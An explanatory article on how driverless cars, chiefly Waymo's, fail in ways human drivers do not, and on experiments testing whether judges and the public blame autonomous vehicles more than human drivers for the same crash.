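# Why driverless cars may be judged more harshly when they fail in ways human drivers do not

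## How do driverless cars fail differently from human drivers?

A driverless car does all the driving within its permitted conditions, so no person has to supervise it or take over. They carry the public in several American cities. The largest American operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened its service to riders in Phoenix in 2020.

These cars crash less often than people do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in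 San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

The mistakes driverless cars still make often differ from those of human drivers. Gizmodo noted that driverless cars have driven into a pond and through an active fire scene. These are non-human errors, meaning mistakes that an attentive and competent human driver would almost never make.

Arguments about how harshly courts, regulators and the public judge driverless cars tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that people blame a machine more than they would blame a person for the same crash. The second is that people blame an error more because no person would have made it. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

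### Sensing, predicting and planning

Driving software has to sense, predict and plan, over and over. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, the software has to find her and measure her position and speed, predict that she will probably swing out around the van, and plan a path for the car that leaves her room.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one model merges the readings from all the sensors into a running account of the objects around the car. A slower model, built on the same kind of AI as chatbots that can interpret pictures, handles unusual scenes. A third component uses the output of both to forecast what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate program then checks the path and blocks it if it breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous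 Miles* (2026) rejects the alternative of a single network that turns images straight into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily tell how such a network reached a decision.

The software uses three main types of sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they can be used to read signs and distinguish a red light from a green one. However, they depend on ambient light, work poorly in glare and darkness, and can only estimate distance, by comparing images. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as during the day, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and rain and fog barely affect it, but its resolution is too low to identify objects well.

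No single sensor is best at everything. One survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), rates lidar best for measuring distance but rates both lidar and cameras poor in heavy rain, fog and snow, where radar does very well. Another, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), reaches the usual conclusion that a car should combine all three. Waymo (2026) does so and adds microphones to pick up sirens. Tesla uses only cameras, arguing that people drive by sight.

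A car that relies on a single sensor can misread the road. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes an old example, in which engineers at Cognata, a driving-simulator company, found that image-recognition software mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones. A child would not make that mistake. Lidar would help because it would detect a flat panel.

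So far, this section has described cars that drive themselves. Most of the automation people can buy, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, is driver assistance. These systems steer and brake, but a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls driver assistance Level 2 and driverless operation Level 4.

Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars fail differently. Supervising a machine is monotonous, IIHS points out, so attention drifts, and many drivers trust the system too much. A driver-assistance crash can therefore combine a software failure with a human one. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the dispute over sensors, describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white tractor-trailers crossing the highway. In both, the software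 did not detect the trailer, and the driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not stop the car. The driver can share the blame for a crash like that, but a driverless car has no driver to share it.

### Easy for whom?

An error looks strange when the task was easy for a person. A task can be easy or hard for a person and, separately, easy or hard for a machine, which gives four combinations.

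| | Easier for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for an attentive person** | Stopping at a working red light in daylight | Staying out of a freeway lane that cones close off |
| **Hard for an attentive person** | Braking for a child who steps out between stopped cars | Reacting to a stopped car just over the crest of a hill |

The word "attentive" matters in that table because human drivers are not always attentive. Stopping at a red light is easy for anyone who is sober, awake and looking, but at any moment some drivers are not, so people still run red lights. Software does not get drunk or sleepy. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. This is only a hint that much of the safety gain comes from routine driving that people already know how to do.

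A machine's reaction time matters in sudden emergencies. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph and hit her. She had minor injuries, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and, using the company's own model, estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so on those figures the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that a human-driven car would have.

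Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model starts only when the child comes into view. A careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because it was drop-off time, there were double-parked cars and a crossing guard, and a child appearing from behind a vehicle is roughly what one should expect there. Waymo's number may well be right about braking, but a single crash can involve both braking, which machines do better, and anticipating danger, which people may do better. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown enough caution for the setting.

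Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026 one drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records Waymo's explanation that its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June, and in November, after further incidents, California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

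Driverless cars can fail at scenes that people handle easily, such as a row of cones. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, attribute this to the way models learn from examples, since rare scenes supply few of them. People fill the gap by inference. If every car ahead slows and steers around the same patch of road, there is something on it, even if you cannot see what. If traffic is crossing the junction in front of you, your light is red. Kimbrell and colleagues wrote rules of this kind by hand and added them to a driving model in a simulator, where the rules caught traffic lights and obstacles that the model had got wrong. However, a simulator is easier than real roads, and nobody can write a rule for every situation.

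Waymo addresses the same problem with its slower model, which interprets images. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it may be clear. A car planning from geometry alone would drive past, but the model can prompt it to turn around. The freeway incidents happened months after Waymo described this model, so it has not fully solved the problem.

Some failures only partly resemble human ones. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). People therefore make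 this mistake too, and a person's wrong answer contributed to the Waymo's. But no human driver would stop for the flashing lights and then ask someone in another state to identify them.

The stopped car over the hill is hard for both human drivers and driverless cars, because no sensor can detect it through the hill. Miller argues that lidar would still have a small advantage, since it detects the car as soon as it comes into view, while cameras need extra time to estimate the distance. It is better to approach the crest slowly, which is Koopman's point again.

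### One program, many cars

One human driver's lapse does not cause another's, even if thousands of people look at their phones on the same afternoon. But the cars in a driverless fleet run copies of the same program. Waymo, for example, trains large models centrally and uses them to train smaller ones that fit on the vehicles. If the program handles some scene badly, every car that meets the scene is liable to handle it badly.

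The clearest case is from Phoenix, where on 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the same wrong prediction. Two human drivers could also have hit the pickup one after the other, but it would have been a coincidence.

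Driverless cars can all share the same defect. The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 cars, and the estimated share with the defect was 100%. CBS News reported that the Austin school district had counted 20 occasions in one school year, by early December 2025, on which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. Waymo said it had found a software fault that contributed to them, and it recalled 3,067 cars. More incidents followed in January.

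Shared software can also make cars fail at the same time. *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (Axios, 2026) reports that many Waymos stopped and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power outage that knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light, so a large outage can leave many of them waiting at once.

A software fix can also reach every car in a fleet. Waymo began installing the construction-zone update on 16 June 2026 and had it on every affected car by 29 June. No comparable method exists for correcting several thousand human drivers in two weeks.

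### A hundred deaths or thirty

Legal responsibility for a crash can rest on someone's conduct or on a defective product. Human drivers are usually accused of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Product liability, a manufacturer's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defect in its product, matters far more for driverless cars because the driver is itself a product.

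Driverless cars could reduce total deaths while killing some people who would have survived with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a region over some period, and driverless cars would kill 30. If 10 of those 30 would have died with human drivers too, driverless cars would save 90 people and kill 20 others, a net saving of 70 lives.

Suppose driverless cars cut deaths by 70%, from 100 to 30, by preventing 90 and causing 20 that human drivers would have avoided. Courts will see only the 30 deaths, because the 90 people who were saved don't know who they are. In two thirds of those cases, the family can truthfully say that a human would have avoided the crash. The share could be even higher, because negligence law compares a driver with a reasonable person, and some of the other 10 might have been killed by a drunk driver but spared by a careful one.

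Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, contrasts two reactions to this kind of arithmetic. A neurosurgeon, writing in the *New York Times*, focuses on the totals and notes that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it. A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* focuses on the victims, and objects that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. This analogy is weaker than it sounds, since drug trials do compare deaths with and without the drug. But pedestrians never agreed to take part in a trial, and the phrase "would have died anyway" can mislead. It is true of the 10 but false of each of the 20, for whom it holds only as a statement about totals.

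Nobody can yet give the real figures with confidence. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier quotes, estimated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million. Splitting the deaths into the 10 and the 20 is even harder, because someone has to judge what a human driver would have done in each crash, and Waymo and Koopman disagreed about that for a crash involving a child in Santa Monica.

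If all 30 people in the example would also have died with human drivers, the net saving would still be 70, but no family could say that a human driver would have spared their relative. If juries still punished the company more than they would have punished a human driver, they would be blaming the machine more for the same crash. In the original example, where 20 of the deaths are new, people might instead judge a death more harshly because a human driver would have prevented it.

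## Do people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash?

Extra blame is the additional blame, fault or damages that people assign to a machine compared with a human in an otherwise identical crash. Verdicts alone cannot isolate it because no two real crashes are alike. Researchers therefore write a short account of an invented crash, tell some participants that a person was driving and others that the car was driving itself, and compare the two groups' judgments.

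In most of these experiments people blame the driverless car more, though the difference is usually small to moderate and depends on the type of crash. When a human and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the human more.

### The taxi and the mirrored building

In the experiment most directly relevant to the courts, *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 trial judges from the United States and Canada who were attending training conferences. They estimate that more than 90% of the judges in the room took part, so the sample was not limited to judges interested in technology.

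In the first study, 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio imagined hearing a woman's claim against a taxi company. She was jaywalking, and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school, when a taxi drove straight into her without braking. She had a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. Light reflecting off a mirrored-glass building had made the road appear clear to either a human driver or a driverless car's sensors. The company ran both human-driven and driverless taxis, which had similar accident rates in the scenario. The judges had to divide responsibility between the woman and the company.

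On average, judges in the experiment put 52% of the fault on the driverless taxi and 43% on the human-driven one. All three states apply a form of comparative negligence that cuts an injured person's compensation by her share of the fault and gives her nothing if she is more at fault than the defendant. If her losses were $10,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the taxi would award her $5,200, and a judge who put 43% on it would award nothing. When the taxi was driverless, 67% of judges put at least half the fault on it, enough for her to recover something, but only 51% did so when a person was driving.

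In Minnesota and Texas, where the human driver was named, judges put 39% of the fault on Brad, 43% on DeShawn and 47% on Bonnie, compared with 52% on the driverless taxi. The difference between Bonnie and the taxi could be due to chance. Significantly more judges put at least half the fault on Bonnie than on Brad (60% against 43%), which Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute to the old prejudice against women drivers. How much extra blame a driverless car gets therefore depends partly on which human driver it is compared with.

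In the second study, another 436 judges set damages. This time the taxi hit a 31-year-old programmer in a crosswalk, again because of a reflection, and left him with a stiff neck, headaches and numbness in one hand. Both sides agreed that the company was fully liable, and they had already settled his medical bills and lost wages, so the judges only had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering. Awards averaged $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a person was driving, a difference of 29%.

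The median award was $100,000 in both groups. Some of the difference in average awards came from the low end, where 21 judges awarded nothing when a person was driving and only nine did when the taxi was driverless. At the high end, 23 judges awarded a million dollars or more against the driverless taxi and 15 against the human-driven one, which could be chance. A few very large awards can raise an average, but Rachlinski and Wistrich still found a significant difference (p = 0.007) using a test that allows for the zeros and reduces the influence of the largest awards. The equal medians are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they look, because awards tend to cluster at round figures and many judges could have gone higher or lower without changing the median.

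The damages result is the less reliable of the two. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many noting they had too little information. The gap was much larger among judges who identified as Republicans, who awarded an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. But only 86 Republicans answered, so the party difference may not appear in a larger sample.

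### What the judges' answers can show

Only the driver changed between the two versions, so the driver must account for the difference. The defendant was the same taxi company in both, so the difference can't be explained by people being happier to take money from a company than from an individual.

The reflection fooled both the human driver and the machine, so this comparison cannot show that people blame machines more for mistakes a human driver would not make. The people judging the crash blamed the machine more for the same mistake.

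People often forgive human drivers for crashes caused by glare. The 9-point gap may therefore mean that the judges held the machine to a higher standard, or that they were lenient with the driver because they know how glare feels. The experiment has no neutral baseline, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Reading a page of text is also very different from hearing a trial. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that a real company would claim credit for adopting a technology that avoids human error, which might make some judges more lenient. In the account, the taxi company was accused of negligence, whereas a real plaintiff could sue the software's maker under product liability. The account also gave the two kinds of taxi similar accident rates, while IIHS found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. A better record might make people more forgiving of the car, or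 it might make each remaining crash seem less forgivable. Some of the judges answered as early as 2017, when hardly anyone had seen a car drive with nobody in it, and Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the effect could fade as the cars become ordinary.

### The same test on the public

Ordinary people give similar answers. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 259 Chinese adults about a crash involving a supermarket chain's vehicle. The vehicle swerves to avoid another that suddenly changes lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In one version a human is driving, and in the other the vehicle is fully automated. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated blame at 6.73 for the automated vehicle and 5.24 for the human driver.

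Psychologists express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Here d was 0.59. Roughly, this means that if you picked one participant at random from each group, the one judging the machine would give the higher rating about two times in three, compared with one in two if there were no extra blame. The judges' 9-point gap gives a d of about 0.37.

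Chu and colleagues' figure probably overstates the difference a little. They asked how much to blame the driver in the human version, but the automated driving system and its manufacturer together in the machine version. Some of the extra blame may be aimed at the company. The judges' experiment avoided this problem by keeping the defendant the same.

People judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver even when the car has hardly done anything wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), whose results Chu and colleagues summarise, asked Americans to judge accidents caused by bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car. Participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's identical action. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, used scenarios in which the vehicle could not avoid a crash.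 It could only hit an obstacle and kill the person inside, or hit the people on the road. In the first experiment, the 360 participants found either action more justifiable when a human driver took it. In a second experiment, calling the car "Alina" and describing it as if it had thoughts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports experiments on crashes of cars that a human and an automated system drive together. Participants blamed the automation and its maker more when the automation caused the crash than they blamed the driver when the driver caused it. They also thought that the victim of the automation deserved more compensation. This matches the damages the judges awarded, although these participants were not lawyers and nobody had told them to ignore who was at fault.

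The gap in Liu and Du's work was smaller than in the supermarket crash. In one of their experiments, with 325 people in China, blame averaged 7.92 for the automation and 7.42 for the driver (d = 0.27). Even this gap may be partly due to the wording. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". Those are different faults, and most people have been inattentive at the wheel themselves.

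### What people expect a machine to be good at

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments are the best evidence on why driverless cars get extra blame, because the extra blame disappeared for one crash. The researchers presented six incidents to 206 people in Britain, telling half that an experienced human was driving and the other half that an advanced computer system was. Both had impeccable safety records. In one incident, a child ran out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerved, hitting a parked car in the worse versions.

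In five of the six incidents, people blamed the computer more than they blamed a human driver. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation between participants, and it appeared only when the vehicle hit something, not after a near miss.

In the sixth incident, pedestrians got off a stopped bus and walked out in front of it, and people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants expected a person to see the bus and guess what was coming, but did not expect as much of a machine. They tested this on another 200 people by rewriting the incidents so that the danger was easier or harder to foresee. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb either looked both ways before stepping out, or stood with their back to the road and stepped out backwards. A stopped vehicle was either a bus, which lets people off, or a lorry.

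People blamed the machine more when there was little warning and the human more when there was plenty. The result is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.032) and explains only about 2% of the variation, so a larger replication would help. Still, it fits common sense, since people expect a computer to react faster than a person and a person to read a street better than a computer.

Zhang and colleagues' finding bears on the Santa Monica crash, where Waymo defended its car's braking and Koopman criticised its failure to anticipate. If the finding holds, the public would judge a machine more harshly for braking late than for failing to foresee a child, but would judge a human driver more harshly for failing to foresee the child. The finding also counts against the idea that people always punish a machine more for missing what a person would have noticed. However, Zhang and colleagues did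 not test any truly bizarre mistakes, and *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found extra blame in both simple and complex situations.

Among several other explanations, Liu and Du favour emotion. Their participants felt worse about the crash when the automation caused it (d = 0.42), and anger tends to increase blame. But in the supermarket crash, people felt no worse about the machine (7.38) than about the human driver (7.43), even though the difference in blame was about twice as large. Emotion may add to the extra blame, but it does not seem to be necessary for it.

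Dislike of the technology does not explain the blame well either. Zhang and colleagues asked people beforehand how much they trusted autonomous vehicles, and the answers had almost no correlation with how much they blamed the computer after the crash. Prior attitudes did predict how much people would trust the computer afterwards. So someone can be enthusiastic about driverless cars and still blame one heavily for hitting a pedestrian.

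Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that a driverless car's crash might also feel like a betrayal because people expect these cars to be safer than human drivers. They cite an experiment in which students awarded punitive damages more often when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. This is a plausible partial explanation, but none of the driving experiments tested it directly.

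### When a human shares the car

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). The study used hypothetical cars with a main driver and a backup whose job was to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake.

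Participants rated blame on a scale up to 100. In the first study, with 786 people, and the second, with 382, the machine's rating depended on who else was in the car:

| Who was driving | Blame on the machine, first study | Blame on the machine, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a second machine as backup | 68.0 | not tested |
| Machine, with a human as backup | 57.2 | 59.5 |
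| Human, with a machine as backup | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The machine received 11 to 27 points less blame when a human shared the blame. In these two studies, the human received about 17 points more than the machine. The size of that gap varies. In the largest of Awad and colleagues' studies, with 2,000 people, the human still received more blame than the machine, but by under 3 points.

In the fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for the trailer. Awad and colleagues note that much of the press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which later inquiries found no evidence. They worry that juries will blame faulty driver-assistance software too little.

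When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. An early version of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reported average blame of 53.4 for an erring human and 49.8 for an erring machine, a difference within the range of chance. Liu and Du found slightly more blame for the machine in a similar situation. Together, these results suggest that extra blame for the machine is small or absent when a human is present and only one party has made a mistake.

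These findings are compatible with the judges' answers because the experiments set different tasks. The taxi case has only one driver to judge, while in the shared car people have to split the blame, and they give more of it to the human. Rachlinski and Wistrich think this is because people expect the machine to be superior, so a human who misuses it looks careless. The early version of Awad and colleagues' paper counts against that idea, since participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, and those ratings did not explain the blame. The human's job as supervisor can't be the only reason either, because the human also took more of the blame as main driver. People may prefer to hold a person responsible when one is present.

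*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study, found that participants mostly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the driver's awareness and ability to intervene had deteriorated. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, a 2023 paper, found that people also held a human driver far more responsible for a crash than an AI assistant that was only advising the driver (d = 1.19).

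*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other, in driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever one broke the rules, and the amount of blame did not depend on whether it was the human or the machine. This is the clearest recent result against the idea that machines get extra blame. Participants may have applied the same standard to both because they saw them side by side. A judge or juror in an ordinary crash case usually sees only one kind of driver and has to imagine the other.

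*The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 paper on how people blame owners and their property, notes that people often blame artificial agents less than humans but self-driving cars more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a mock-juror study of generative AI, also interprets the research as showing that whether machines are blamed more or less than humans depends on the comparison. It adds that moral blame and financial responsibility can differ, so a blame rating is only a rough guide to what anyone would have to pay.

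In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people gave the user of a fully autonomous vehicle little blame for hitting a pedestrian, and gave a lot to the manufacturer and the government. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a Chinese paper on responsibility for driverless-car crashes, reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, who held a robotaxi passenger more responsible than an ordinary taxi passenger for the same injury, although neither had any control over the car. These results are compatible, since a robotaxi passenger can get little blame and still get more than a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

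### Is the extra blame a mistake?

Rachlinski and Wistrich describe the judges' answers as biased. Chu and colleagues leave open whether harsher judgements are a bias. They suggest that such judgements could reflect reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar technology or a fair demand that an advanced machine do better than a person, or could put useful pressure on companies to improve.

There is a decent case that the judges divided the fault sensibly. A driver dazzled by a reflection off a building has a fraction of a second to react, while the engineers had years to think about reflections and might have tested the car badly. Because the cars share a program, the crash is also evidence about the whole fleet, whereas a dazzled human driver's crash is little evidence about other drivers.

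But the judges knew the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. The driverless cars' record would already include the effects of any weakness the whole fleet shared, just as the human drivers' record includes the effects of their many separate lapses. If the totals are the same, the shared weakness has not made the streets more dangerous. It may still be easier to fix, which is a reason to hold the company responsible for fixing it, but that doesn't mean the company caused more harm.

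The extra damages are much harder to defend, because the company's liability was already settled and compensation for pain and suffering is supposed to depend on how much the victim suffers, not on who was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich consider whether the judges imagined the driverless car hitting at a higher speed, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, but the descriptions of the injury were identical. They also suggest that the judges may have wanted to punish the company, as mock jurors sometimes do through awards that are only meant to compensate.

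They propose that judges deliberate and write down why a driverless car deserves different treatment, so that weak reasons become visible. They did not test this on the taxi case. In their earlier research on other mental shortcuts, having judges explain their decisions made no difference.

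## Is an error worse in people's eyes when no human would make it?

Most experiments on extra blame, including the judges' experiment, keep the error fixed and vary the driver. They cannot show whether people would blame the machine even more for an error that no human driver would make. To test that, researchers have to vary the error too.

Non-human errors, such as driving past a row of cones into a closed lane, happen in situations that an attentive person finds easy, and people tend to blame any driver for failing at something easy. They could therefore blame a driverless car heavily for such an error without caring that it was strange.

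### Simple, complex and novel situations

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado studied part of this problem using short stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. They varied both the driver and the situation. In a simple situation, most people would seldom go wrong. A complex situation adds something that takes more skill to handle. A novel situation is one that drivers rarely meet and that requires an inference outside their training. For example, a stopped vehicle might block the lane so that the only way past is to cross the centre line illegally. Most people would work that out, but a program that learned from examples might not.

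In the first study, 198 people each read six stories. A person's stories were either all about a human or all about a machine, and were set either all in simple situations or all in complex ones. People blamed the machine more than the human, and blamed both more when the situation was simple.

In the second study, which added the novel situations, 317 participants read five stories each. On a scale up to 100, blame averaged 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants again blamed the machine more overall. The evidence for this gap was clear in novel and complex situations but inconclusive in simple ones.

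Franklin and colleagues were surprised that people blamed the machine more than a human driver in both novel and complex situations. They had thought people might go easier on a machine in novel situations, because software struggles with unfamiliar scenes, and harder on it in complex ones, because it reacts quickly. People rated the same situation as harder when a machine was driving, but they did not treat the difficulty as an excuse.

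A mistake in a simple situation is the closest these stories come to a non-human error, and it attracted the most blame for both machines and human drivers. If people punished machines specifically for failing where a human would not, the machine's extra blame should have been largest in simple situations, but that is where it was least certain. The scale may have limited the difference, since people already blame a human heavily for a simple mistake, which leaves less room to rate the machine higher.

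The design also limited how odd the mistakes could be. No story described a car driving into a pond, for example, because half the participants read about a human making the mistakes, so every story had to be plausible for a human driver.

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues blamed the human more than the machine when there was plenty of warning. Zhang and colleagues think "difficulty" is too coarse a measure. A situation can be difficult because it is rare, because visibility is poor or because traffic is heavy, and people may expect a machine to cope well with some of these and badly with others. This could be why their study found an exception and the one by Franklin and colleagues did not.

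### Trust after an easy failure

Psychologists have studied odd failures for longer outside driving, though they mostly measure trust in a machine, not blame. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. The aid missed easy targets for some participants and only hard ones for others. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard targets, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

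The likely reason, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), is that people use their own eyesight to guess what a machine can see. In Müller's first experiment, 33 participants viewed image sequences of people near railway tracks. A red highlight covered everyone an AI had supposedly detected, although Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

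The rating averaged 95 when the AI missed nobody, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. Missing someone in plain sight lowered the rating further, but the additional 12 points were less than half of the 29-point drop for missing someone who was hard to see.

The missed person's position mattered more. The AI scored 36 when it missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when it missed one far away and clear of the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and was only meant to detect people, but they still scored it lower when the person was in danger. People who judge a real crash also know how it ended, and the harm may affect their judgment more than the oddness of the mistake. Müller did not ask anyone to rate a human lookout, so we cannot tell from her experiments whether a human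 would lose the same 12 points for an obvious miss.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, summarise the finding as people penalising simple tools more harshly than human advisers for minor mistakes. They also cite contrary research in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's or rely too much on automation.

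Anthis and colleagues ran one of the few experiments designed to test whether people lose more confidence in an AI tool when it fails at easy tasks than at hard ones. Their 577 American participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated. They then bid money for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A lower bid meant less confidence.

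Before collecting the data, Anthis and colleagues predicted that easy failures would lower the bids more than hard ones. People bid 27 cents on average after one failure and 21 cents after five, but they bid 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). On a questionnaire, easy failures did lower people's expectations of what AI could do for them more than hard ones, which is similar to earlier findings that people rate a model as less accurate when it fails at a task described as easy.

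The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, so the study could have missed a real difference of one or two cents. The stakes were also tiny. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a machine that fails in unhuman ways if they can learn the pattern, as they do with a calculator that is superb at arithmetic and useless at everything else. That may be true of people deciding whether to use a tool, but it is less obviously true of people judging a tool that has hurt a stranger. A passenger who learns that a robotaxi handles traffic cones badly can avoid it near roadworks, whereas a juror who learns the same thing may ask why the company let it drive there.

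### Why a strange error might seem worse

Researchers have proposed several causes of extra blame, most of which could explain why people blame machines more in general. To explain why people would judge a strange error more harshly, a cause must also have a stronger effect when a human would have avoided the mistake.

High expectations of machines could make errors that no human would make seem worse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, an assumption that a machine will perform flawlessly, as a possible reason people underrate automation that is good but imperfect. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* reviews evidence that, when expectations are high, trust falls further after a machine's error than after a human's. Nobody expects a near-perfect driver to miss a row of cones, so errors like this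 should shock people most.

The driving data give little support to the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to make fewer mistakes. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, participants said they had expected a mistake slightly more from the machine than from the human, though they were asked after five stories about crashes, which may have influenced their answers. Franklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that people think machines drive worse than humans and still demand that they drive better. Participants who trusted driverless cars more did blame the machine more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no such link.

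Another proposed cause is that people cannot put themselves in the machine's place. Drivers can imagine being dazzled by the sun, but few can imagine looking straight at a row of cones and not understanding what it means. Mayer and colleagues found milder judgments for the car they called "Alina", which fits this idea, but their scenarios involved a choice between deaths, not an error.

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection that involved either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car. Participants who read about the car rated it, on average, only 23 out of 100 for how human-like it was. Those ratings did not explain the difference in blame between the car and the taxi driver.

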